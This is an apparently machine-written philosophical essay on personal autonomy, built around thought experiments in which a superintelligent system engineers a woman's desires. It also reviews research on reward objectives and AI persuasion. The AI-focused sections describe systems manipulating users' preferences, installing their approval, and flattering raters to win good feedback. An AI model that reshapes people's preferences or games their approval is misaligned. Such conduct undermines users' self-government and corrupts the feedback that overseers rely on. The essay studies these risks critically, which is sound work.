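# Theories of personal autonomy and preferences engineered by superintelligent AI

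## What makes a preference one's own, and six cases to test it

Personal autonomy is the condition of governing oneself by motives that are one's own. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and the Greeks applied it to city-states that made their own laws. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy: Normative*, it became a common description of persons only during the Enlightenment, above all through Immanuel Kant, for whom an autonomous will gives itself the moral law. Philosophers now call that moral autonomy and distinguish it from personal autonomy, which someone can exercise in choosing a job or a flat, and which on most accounts an immoral person can have. The present debate about personal autonomy began in the 1970s with two American philosophers, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who wanted to work out which decisions deserve protection from paternalism,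 the practice of overruling people for their own good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, they thought a decision deserves protection when it comes from the person's own values and commitments.

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, observed that virtually any judgment of a person's welfare, integrity or moral status presumes that her preferences are in some important sense her own. He added that nobody is self-made. People get their wants from parents, schools, neighbours and luck, so a preference need not originate with a person to be her own. It is difficult to say which influences take self-government away from a person and which merely help to form the person who governs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), all accounts of autonomy are attempts to answer this question. Philosophers agree on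 the standard threats, such as brainwashing and addiction, but disagree about what makes them threats.

Now suppose the influence comes from a digital mind, an artificial system with a mind of its own that is far more capable than any human. It might understand a woman well enough to give her a desire, her approval of that desire, and her considered opinion of how she came to have both. The digital mind would then have produced most of the evidence philosophers ordinarily use to judge whether the desire is hers.

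### Freedom, competence and authenticity

Autonomy is different from freedom of action. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, quotes Frankfurt's rough definition of the latter, the freedom to do what one wants to do. Autonomy concerns the wants themselves. A prisoner who longs to go home has a desire of his own and no freedom to act on it. A man whom a hypnotist has caused to want a cigarette can stroll to the shop and buy one; he does what he wants, and the doubt is about whose want it is. (Some writers, following Isaiah Berlin, use "positive freedom" for something very close to autonomy. The contrast holds for freedom understood as the absence of obstacles.)

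Philosophers distinguish global autonomy, which belongs to a whole person, from local autonomy, which a person has with respect to a single desire, value or trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous people in general but, on some views, helpless about this one activity. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, sets out to defend the local sense and extends it from desires to values, character traits and tendencies. Marina Oshana, whose theory centres on social conditions, writes about whole lives. Two theorists can seem to contradict each other about a case when one is discussing a desire and the other is discussing the person who has it.

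Accounts of autonomy can set a low or a high bar. Basic autonomy is the modest status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. Ideal autonomy is maximal authenticity, free of all manipulative or self-distorting influences, and very few people, if any, reach it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous, apart from those who have debilitating disorders or live under oppressive conditions. This constraint is easy to forget when the examples are about mind control. It is easy to write a theory on which hypnosis undermines autonomy if the theory is also allowed to imply that ordinary parental influence does.

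Accounts of autonomy usually include two kinds of conditions. Competence conditions concern abilities such as reasoning, self-control, a decent memory and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires a competent person acts on are her own, and they often require that she be able to endorse those desires, meaning that she approves of them on reflection. A person can meet either kind of condition without meeting the other. A man with no resolve may know exactly what he cares about but never manage to live by it, and a cult recruit may plan, budget and argue skillfully for aims that the cult's leader put into him.

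Some philosophers think autonomy also requires conditions outside the person, such as a range of worthwhile options, a degree of social freedom and recognition from other people. Oshana considers such conditions necessary. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him, Christman holds that a person is autonomous if she has formed an authentic view of herself and has the abilities to live by it, even if her surroundings give her no chance to do so.

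### Four theories in outline

A procedural theorist judges a desire by how the person holds it or reached it, whatever the desire is for. A substantive theorist also requires certain values, options or social conditions. On a historical theory, autonomy depends partly on how the desire came about. On a relational theory, a person's relations to others either strengthen or weaken her autonomy or are part of what autonomy is. A theory can be of more than one of these types.

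Frankfurt's theory is procedural and not historical. On his view, a desire is a person's own when she endorses it by a higher-order desire, which is a desire about her own desires. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also gives a procedural theory, but he counts endorsement only if the person reached it independently. Christman's theory is procedural and historical. On his view, whether a preference is a person's own depends on whether she would reject it on learning its history. Oshana's theory is substantive and relational, since she understands autonomy as control over one's life, secured by social relations.

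Other writers classify these theories slightly differently. *Disputing Autonomy* (Anderson 2008) reserves "procedural" for Dworkin, Christman and their allies and calls Frankfurt's approach "structural". *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* (2024) puts Oshana among the "strong" substantive theorists, who place direct limits on the preferences or relationships an autonomous person can have.

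### Ines and the digital mind

Ines is a competent adult who values running her own affairs. She comes to want a digital mind to decide where she lives, what work she does and how she spends her money, and on reflection she endorses this desire. The six cases differ in how she acquires it.

1. *Overnight rewrite.* While Ines sleeps, the digital mind installs the desire in her together with her endorsement of it. It leaves her memories alone. She wakes up remembering that she used to prize her independence, and finds that she now thinks otherwise.
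2. *Rewrite with installed approval.* The digital mind does the same, and also makes her approve of its having shaped her. Then it tells her everything, including where that approval came from.
3. *Gradual steering.* Over several years the digital mind tells Ines only true things. She hears how many hours people lose to paperwork on the evening after she files her taxes, and how well a colleague's delegated house move went in the week that her own falls through. The digital mind chooses and times these truths so that she will arrive at the desire, and she does arrive at it, by thinking.
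4. *Designed upbringing.* The digital mind arranged her childhood, from her schools and stories to her friends, so that she would grow up wanting this. Here the opening description of Ines does not apply, because she never valued running her own affairs and the desire replaced nothing.
5. *Unused power.* The digital mind could reshape Ines at will and never does. Her desire grows out of her own experience, as it would have if the digital mind had lacked the power.
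6. *Ordinary twin.* A woman just like Ines has the same desire and the same endorsement, and both come from an ordinary life: a tiring job, some bad decisions about money, a sister who delegates everything and seems happier for it. No digital mind has touched her or could. The one to which she would hand her affairs is so far only something she has read about.

In the first four cases, the digital mind is a shaper, someone who deliberately brings about another's preference. Ines's approval in those cases is an engineered endorsement because the shaper brought about both her desire and her approval of it.

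In all six cases the woman reasons, remembers and carries out her plans as well as most adults do. Nobody coerces her, so if she signs her affairs over, she is doing what she wants. The cases also assume that the digital mind would choose for her at least as well as she would choose for herself. This assumption separates whether the desire is good for her from whether it is hers, since people often want foolish things that are entirely their own.

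Ines's desire resembles that of Thomas Hill's well-known Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and counts her own interests, when she forms any, as less important than his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists such excessive deference among the "hard cases" on which feminist philosophers disagree. Some hold that habitual servility leaves no self to which autonomy could apply. Marilyn Friedman, writing about women who stay in abusive marriages out of religious or moral conviction, replies that a person's choice can still be autonomous when she knowingly ranks her own future autonomy below something else she really cares about. Ines's desire raises the same difficulty, because it is one preference among many and satisfying it would take most of the others out of her control.

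### What each case isolates

The overnight rewrite tests whether speed matters. Ines goes to bed with one set of values and wakes with another, so she has no time to notice the change and resist it. But the rewrite also bypasses her, meaning that it produces attitudes by a route that avoids her capacities to assess and control them. Speed and bypassing are separable, since a shaper could spread the same rewrite over a thousand nights and still bypass her reasoning. Anyone who objects to the overnight case because it is sudden should therefore say whether the slow version is also objectionable.

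The second case adds installed approval. The ordinary remedy for manipulation is to tell the victim what happened and see whether she still wants the thing. Here the digital mind makes that disclosure fully and truthfully, but only after it has engineered her to react with approval.

The gradual steering case tests whether it matters that Ines used her own reasoning. The digital mind tells no lies, and Ines draws every inference herself. Philosophers already disagree about deception, which is a similar case. Sarah Buss holds that someone's practical reasoning is her own if she determines how she responds to the considerations before her, however she came to be aware of them. Critics reply that this conception of autonomy is too thin to be right. If Buss is right about lies, her point should hold at least as well for truths. But the digital mind knew in advance which truths, in which order,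 would lead Ines to the desire, and chose them for that reason.

The designed upbringing differs from the first three cases because there is no earlier Ines who valued her independence, so a critic can't object on her behalf. Susan Wolf's JoJo, whose sadistic tyrant of a father raises him to share his values, is a human precedent. However, Wolf is troubled by JoJo's inability to tell right from wrong, which Ines can do.

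If someone has the power to shape a person's preferences but never uses it, only the existence of that power could threaten the person's autonomy. Greenspan describes a similar example from Frankfurt's work on moral responsibility, the "dormant addiction". A man who does not know that he is addicted to a drug decides to take it simply because he likes its effects, although the addiction would have made him take it anyway. The addiction is a backup factor and plays no part in what actually happens. For Frankfurt, responsibility depends on what actually explains the action, not on causes that would have produced it otherwise. It is less obvious that the same is true of autonomy, particularly if autonomy depends on who holds power over a person's life.

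The ordinary twin is the control case. If a theorist denies that the twin's desire is autonomous, she is objecting to the desire itself or to the life that would follow from satisfying it, not to the digital mind's engineering. If she accepts the twin's desire as autonomous but not the desire from the designed upbringing, she must explain the difference, since neither woman chose her childhood.

### The question

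A philosopher can use each of the four theories to test whether Ines's desire is autonomous. Depending on the theory, the philosopher examines what Ines endorses, how she came to endorse it, how she responds to the history of her desire, or what her social circumstances are. The question is which theories still count the desire as autonomous when the shaper may have manufactured what the philosopher examines.

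Reflection can expose an implanted desire only if the manipulator has not also altered the judgments used to assess it. Critics of Frankfurt and Dworkin have long pointed out that a manipulated or oppressed person's reflective judgments may be as distorted as the desires she is judging. On Frankfurt's later view, a person is free if she is satisfied with her own will. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) argues that satisfaction is not enough, and that we also need to know how she came to be satisfied. A human manipulator usually leaves untouched something that the victim can later use against him, such as a memory, a friend's testimony or a habit of suspicion, but a digital mind can tamper with those as well.

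A theory can go wrong here in two ways. It can count a desire as the person's own because the shaper forged the input to the theory's test, or it can rule out the shaper's influence with a condition so strict that the ordinary twin and most other adults fail it too. A theory that requires endorsement to be free from "distorting" influences must also explain which influences distort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns about historical conditions that it is very hard to separate reasoning that confers autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without tacitly relying on the notion of autonomy that the theory was supposed to explain.

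## How an artificial system could shape what people endorse

Ines could come to want a digital mind to run her affairs without anyone intending it. Suppose developers train a system to keep her satisfied. It can do that by giving her what she wants, or by changing what she wants into something easier to supply. Training rewards both methods unless the developers have ruled out the second.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging better habits. So the assistant soothes her, and she goes back to fast food without guilt. She ends up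 endorsing the assistant's influence, although she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made the request. Alice's assistant may have no intentions, unlike a shaper, which acts deliberately. But a far more capable system with the same training would have the same incentive and be better able to act on it.

### Whose preferences do the scoring

Engineers usually specify a system's goal with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The standard framework, the Markov decision process, consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the system, the probabilities that an action will lead from one state to another, and one fixed reward function. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward.

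Carroll and colleagues add a set of possible preference states for the person, each written θ. They call these "cognitive states" because θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function. The system's action now affects both the next state of the world and the next θ.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates the same material at +100. He would then want the system to keep showing it to him even if he lost his new outlook. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so someone has to decide which preferences count before calling any policy the best.

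There are three obvious ways to decide. Let e(t) be what happens in period t, θ(t) the person's preference state in that period, and R(θ, e) the score that someone in state θ gives to e. Over H periods, a designer could add up:

- *Real-time reward*, the sum of R(θ(t), e(t)), which scores each period by the preferences held in that period.
- *Initial reward*, the sum of R(θ(0), e(t)), which scores every period by the preferences held at the start.
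- *Final reward*, the sum of R(θ(H), e(t)), which scores every period by the preferences held at the end.

### Ten periods with Ines

The same outcome can score very differently by a person's old and new preferences, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system helps Ines with her affairs for ten periods. At the start, she wants to make her own decisions and have help with the paperwork, and she scores each period of that arrangement at 5. The system could instead spend the first period turning her into someone who wants everything decided for her. Nothing else would get done in that period, so it scores 0 by either set of preferences. The system would then decide everything for the other nine periods, each of which scores 9 by her new preferences and 1 by her old ones.

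| Scoring | Serve her present preference | Reshape her preference | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × 9 = 81 | Reshaping |
| Initial reward | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 | Serving |
| Final reward | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × 9 = 81 | Reshaping |

Real-time reward favours reshaping when there are enough periods for the later gains to exceed the loss in the first. Over n periods reshaping earns 9(n − 1) and serving earns 5n, so serving earns more over two periods (10 to 9) and reshaping earns more from three onwards (18 to 15 over three). Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two preference states and no way back from the second. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then over a long enough run every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person.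 They argue that some recommender systems, which choose videos or posts for users, already roughly maximise real-time reward. Developers train these systems to maximise clicks over time, and each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks.

Making the system plan less far ahead would protect Ines, but it doesn't work in general. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and reduces the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system is more likely to serve it than a far-sighted one.

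Final reward also favours reshaping, and for a worse reason. The 81 is the score Ines gives after being reshaped, and the 50 is the score she gives if the system serves her without changing her, so the system's choice determines which Ines does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues describe this objective as a carte blanche for influence, and with Bob a single period is enough, since only the converted Bob scores it. They think that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward. People rate an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering them or sounding authoritative.

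Initial reward favours serving Ines, by 50 to 9. It protects whatever preference a person has when the scoring starts, so it is not a reliable safeguard, even though it resembles asking Ines's earlier self. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist by then, a system that maximises initial reward will keep him one, and will convert him back if he drifts away. If scoring starts the morning after Ines's overnight rewrite, it protects the engineered preference. After a designed upbringing, there is no earlier adult preference to go back to.

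Maximising initial reward can also lead someone into a life they will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to dislike being one. A system that maximises initial reward motivates him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though he scores every period at −10.

They compare eight objectives. One scores outcomes by the preferences the person would have developed if the system had done nothing, so the system would not try to help her improve on those preferences. The most cautious objective allows only policies that she would rate at least as highly as inaction in every preference state she could reach. Suppose that inaction would be worth 3 a period to the old Ines. Reshaping then fails, because she scores it at 9 in total and inaction at 30. Serving passes only if the new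 Ines would also prefer the old kind of help to none. In Bob's case only inaction passes. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence in some settings or is too cautious to be practical.

### Influence that the numbers cannot tell apart

One could defend real-time reward by arguing that the system ought to reshape Ines because 81 is more than 50 and she is the one who benefits. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes satisfaction adds up over time and that one self's 9 is on the same scale as another self's 5. Both assumptions are contested. Even if both were true, it would follow only that the reshaped Ines is better satisfied, not that the desire is hers.

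In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she won't feel like it. This case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, including the numbers. Yet many people would give some authority to Diana's judgement after exercising and none to Bob's after his conversion. Carroll and colleagues infer that no general scoring rule is guaranteed to pick the right behaviour from the structure alone. One could object that the description is incomplete, and that the two cases would differ if the reward functions contained everything relevant. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this incompleteness, but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant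 in practice.

Among other things, the model omits how Diana and Bob came to like what they now like, and whether either of them wanted to become a person who likes it. People in the model score the system's actions but can't directly score a change from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such scores, partly to capture personal autonomy. This would help if Ines dislikes being changed and the system consults her before changing her. It wouldn't help if the system installed her approval, because her opinion of being changed would also be part of θ, which the system's actions can alter.

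These cases are all toy examples. They show that an objective can fail, but not that any existing system behaves this way. How much real systems change what people endorse is an empirical question.

### Opinions and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group talked to a chatbot about a nonpolitical topic.

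The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further.

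That lead seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In a second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 of the debaters using the AI that had beaten them, and limited an AI system to human speed and message length. The limited system and the coached debaters did equally well. Across the conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, whether or not the claims were accurate.

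The digital mind in Ines's case works by understanding her, and a system that does no better than good debaters when it has to write at their pace hasn't shown an unusual understanding of anyone. However, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. If that association is causal, a system using only true statements, as in gradual steering, might be almost as persuasive, provided it had enough of them.

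The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI system or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI system raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated their views again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment made a new decision about giving roughly four and a half months later, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had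 a detectable effect on it.

A shift of 1.9 points after a single short chat is small, but it is surprising that it lasted at all. We can't tell from it what years of daily conversation would do. Small effects might accumulate, or people might get used to the arguments and stop responding. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

### Reliance in ordinary use

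People who use a chatbot at home usually want help from it, and some ask it what to think. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The team had language models rate and summarise the conversations to protect users' privacy.

On one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her values, or her actions do not fit her values. Deference alone doesn't count, since adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them. Ines is therefore not disempowered just because she wants a digital mind to run her affairs. It depends on whether that want is authentic to her values, which is what philosophers would dispute if the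 want was engineered.

Transcripts rarely reveal what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of users handing over their moral judgment or their decisions were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment. Users asked whether a partner was manipulative and accepted the answer, or asked for the exact words of a message and sent it. The language model that rated the conversations was within one step of a human's rating, on a four-step scale, more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a loose standard for counting rare events, and Sharma and colleagues warn against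 treating the rates as precise.

They also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred, and found them for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users regretted having sent messages that Claude had drafted, and a typical complaint was "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no actual distortion of value judgments in this sample. But their method depends heavily on the user expressing regret or resentment in the same conversation, and a woman whose approval has been installed sees nothing to regret. Even among users who had acted on false beliefs, most went on believing them.

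Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when the conversation had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and also when they had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, and those signs often included regret. This fits the worry about final reward, because a user's approval afterward did not show that the influence had been harmless.

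There is weaker evidence that training rewards chatbots for disempowering answers because people approve of them. Developers often train chatbots using a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it favoured did not reduce the rate of disempowering answers, and raised it little, if at all.

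The persuasion experiments measured agreement with policies and small gifts to charity, and the Claude study measured reliance and distortion. None of this research tested whether a system can change which of their own desires people endorse. Someone can move twelve points towards a policy without having any view about whether she wants to be the sort of person who supports it, and a user who gives a thumbs up is rating a conversation, not a desire. To show that a system had engineered Ines's endorsement, a researcher would need to ask her what she thinks of her wish to delegate, before and after the system's influence, and show that the system had changed her answer as well as the wish.

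### Limits on how preferences may change

If any system that people use for long will affect what they want, its designers could try to govern the change instead of pretending to prevent it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose this. They argue that preferences come in layers, from passing wants through practical goals to identity and values, and that people form them through interaction with their surroundings, including their tools. A system should pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being over time, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints:

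- *Inner coherence.* Conflict between the layers of her preferences, added up over the whole period, stays below a limit.
- *Reflective endorsement.* Looking back with the preferences she has at the end, she would not much prefer that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences do not move too far from where a baseline policy would have taken them, either in one step or in total.
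- *Epistemic integrity.* Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences are not expected to grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

The rewrite of Ines's preferences that also installs her approval of it could satisfy four of these. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the woman judging the rewrite is the one it produced. A thorough system would align every layer of her preferences, leaving no inner conflict. The system tells her the truth about what it did, so it adds no factual errors. It can hardly be uncertain about a preference it has just written, so uncertainty gives it little reason to keep her options open.

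That leaves bounded influence, where a limit on each step would catch the overnight change if the designers set it low enough. Gradual steering could stay under that limit every day for years, so only the limit on the total would catch it.

Bounded influence measures how far a preference moves, not whether the change was legitimate, so it treats Diana and Bob alike because their preferences move equally far. A good teacher may change what a student cares about more than a manipulator changes what a voter cares about. Kanwal and Tran respond that the baseline should depend on the context, and that for an educational system it might be what a human tutor would have done. This is sensible, but choosing that baseline already assumes that a tutor's influence is acceptable.

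They concede much of this. They say a baseline of no intervention is not good enough when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, and that their framework leaves alignment underdetermined until someone decides "which changes should count as improvements". They present the five constraints as one possible set and leave the numerical limits open. One merit of the proposal is that a designer who must set a number for permissible influence can be asked to defend it. To do so, she would need an account of when a change in preferences is legitimate. If she says a change is legitimate when the person endorses it, the system that shapes the person's preferences can also produce that endorsement.

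## Frankfurt: endorsement by a higher-order desire

A designer who wants to permit only the changes a person endorses has to say what it means to endorse a desire. Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Gary Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will* alongside his own criticism. Many animals have desires, and some seem to deliberate about how to satisfy them. Frankfurt observed that people also want to have certain desires and to be rid of others. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) traced this to our ability to divide our consciousness. For example, a woman can feel envious, notice the envy as if from a distance, and disapprove of it.

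### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something. Everyone has many, and most never lead to action. Frankfurt uses the word "will" for the desire that moves someone to act, or would move her if she acted. When Ines signs her affairs over to the digital mind, she might want to be free of paperwork and also want to keep her savings in her own hands. If the desire to be free of paperwork moves her to sign, that desire is her will.

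A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them better if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly put it out of reach before the craving starts. Frankfurt cares more about second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves her to act. She can want this only if she already has the first-order desire. A shaper who wants Ines to endorse delegating her affairs must therefore give her both the desire to delegate and the wish to act on it.

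Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. Animals, very young children and perhaps some adults are wantons. A wanton can be clever about getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. Frankfurt's example is two drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to be his will. When he takes the drug, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him, because he identifies with his desire to refrain. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he identifies with neither, so taking the drug isn't a defeat for him.

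A person makes one of her desires "more truly" her own by taking its side. The 1971 paper sets almost no standards for how she does this. Her second-order volition need not express a moral view, she may form it capriciously, and Frankfurt places no essential restriction on its basis, "if any". The condition therefore places very few limits on how a shaper could bring about her endorsement.

### A free will and an endorsed will

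Frankfurt then introduces a willing addict, whose craving is as irresistible as the other addicts' but who is delighted with it and would try to renew it if it began to fade. Frankfurt argues that this addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But he still takes the drug freely and "of his own free will", because he is acting on the desire he wants to act on.

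In Frankfurt's sense, a person has a free will only if she is able to make a different first-order desire effective. She acts of her own free will if she does something because she wants to and the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. Christian Rostbøll argues in *Freedom as Satisfaction?* that much of the literature neglects this difference, and that Frankfurt himself later stopped requiring an alternative and required only that the two levels of desire agree. Frankfurt always thought such agreement was enough for moral responsibility, so the willing addict may be responsible for taking the drug even though he could not have willed otherwise.

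Frankfurt's 1971 account was about free will and responsibility, and it was largely other philosophers who turned it into a theory of personal autonomy. Whittingham's *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy* gives the usual version, that we act autonomously when we act on desires we endorse. On this reading, autonomy corresponds to acting of one's own free will, and the willing addict is autonomous when he takes the drug. Some readers find that hard to believe. Rostbøll points out that the addict may have adapted his approval to a craving he could not resist, and that Frankfurt's account does not distinguish this from approval he reached independently of the craving.

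Responsibility doesn't automatically imply autonomy. One could hold Ines responsible for signing her affairs away, in the sense that she can't complain if people treat the signature as hers, and still doubt that she was governing herself. Buss and Westlund (2018), however, hold in *Notes to Personal Autonomy* that the minimal conditions for governing one's own action are the conditions for being accountable for it. If they are right, what Frankfurt says about the responsibility of manipulated people also applies to their autonomy, at least in a modest sense of the word.

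### The regress and Frankfurt's answers

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson questioned why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire. He asked whether a person could be a wanton about her second-order desires, since she might have two that conflict and not care which prevails. He argued that adding second-order desires to a conflict among first-order ones only increases the number of competing desires. If a third-order desire has to settle the conflict, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

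Frankfurt had anticipated the problem. In 1971 he wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can properly refuse to consider whether he wants to want that. Watson objected that if a decisive commitment just means declining to go any higher, it is arbitrary. If the commitment supplies the authority, the hierarchy isn't needed, because people can commit themselves directly to courses of action, as he thought they usually do. Someone deciding where to live asks which place would be best, and only rarely asks which of her desires should win.

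The shaper can easily meet the 1971 condition by installing the commitment along with the desire. On Watson's alternative, a person acts freely when her motives follow her values, meaning the ends and principles that she would put forward in a cool and honest moment as those of a good life. The shaper could install those values too. Watson conceded in his introduction to the volume that worries about brainwashing apply to his essay as well as to Frankfurt's.

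In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt granted that a desire does not have authority merely because it is higher-order. According to Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt also admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", and he tried to clarify it with an example from arithmetic. A man works out a sum and checks it. He could keep checking forever, but at some point he accepts the answer without reservation because he believes any further accurate check would confirm it. Stopping there is not arbitrary, since he has no remaining doubt. Similarly, a person commits herself decisively to a desire when she believes no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. She is wholehearted when her higher-order volitions do not conflict.

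The comparison is less reassuring in Ines's case. A sum has a right answer whatever the man believes, and a friend can find his mistake. When Ines asks whether she really wants to be moved by her desire to delegate, she consults her other attitudes, which the shaper may also have produced. The shaper can make her believe that further reflection would confirm her choice and also make that belief true, so that every review she carries out reaches the same conclusion.

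In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt next tried to stop the regress without adding another act or attitude. A person can make a decision without supporting it, so she must also be satisfied with the higher-order desire that endorses her will. She is satisfied if she has no interest in changing things. Buss and Westlund describe this satisfaction as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". An absence needs no endorsement from a higher level, so no new question arises about where its authority comes from.

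A sedated woman has no interest in changing things either, but Frankfurt did not want to count her as satisfied in his sense. He therefore required the absence of interest to be reflective, meaning that it derives from her understanding and evaluation of her own condition. Rostbøll doubts that satisfaction can be both an absence and reflective. If she has evaluated her condition, she seems to have taken a stance towards it, and one can ask whether she endorses that stance. If she has taken no stance, she looks much like the wanton, to whom desires merely happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* reads the later Frankfurt differently, as requiring active identification, so that an addict who had drearily given up the struggle would not count as identifying with her craving.

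Whichever reading is right, the requirement excludes only a crude shaper, such as a digital mind that kept Ines docile by dulling her reflection or one that left her resigned. Our shaper leaves her ability to reflect intact. She considers her new desire, fully understands what it involves, and finds no attitude in herself that opposes it. The shaper has to remove more attitudes than it would have under Frankfurt's 1971 account, but it can do this.

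The regress arises among the attitudes a person has at a single time, and each of Frankfurt's answers to it adds another fact about her psychology at that time. But a manipulator that can produce one attitude can presumably produce another. Frankfurt's answers therefore protect people only from manipulators who produce some of the required attitudes but not all of them, as human manipulators usually do.

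### Frankfurt accepts the result

Frankfurt accepted this from the start and did not treat it as a refutation. Near the end of the 1971 paper he wrote that some agency other than the person may be responsible, even morally responsible, for her enjoying freedom of the will. In a footnote he imagined that someone had deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. Both men might then be fully responsible for the drug-taking, though neither solely, just as two people who each flick a switch for the same light may both be fully responsible for its going on. So if Ines's signature is her own act, that does not excuse the shaper.

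In *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), Frankfurt considered two ways a devil or neurologist might control someone's mind. The controller might produce each of the subject's mental states by a fresh intervention. Frankfurt thought such a subject would not be a person at all, since only the controller's choices would connect the events of his history. Or the controller might give the subject a stable character and then alter it rarely or never, so that his later thoughts and actions came from that character as he responded to the world. In that case, Frankfurt saw no reason to deny that the subject could act freely and be responsible, as anyone else can, by identifying with some of his desires.

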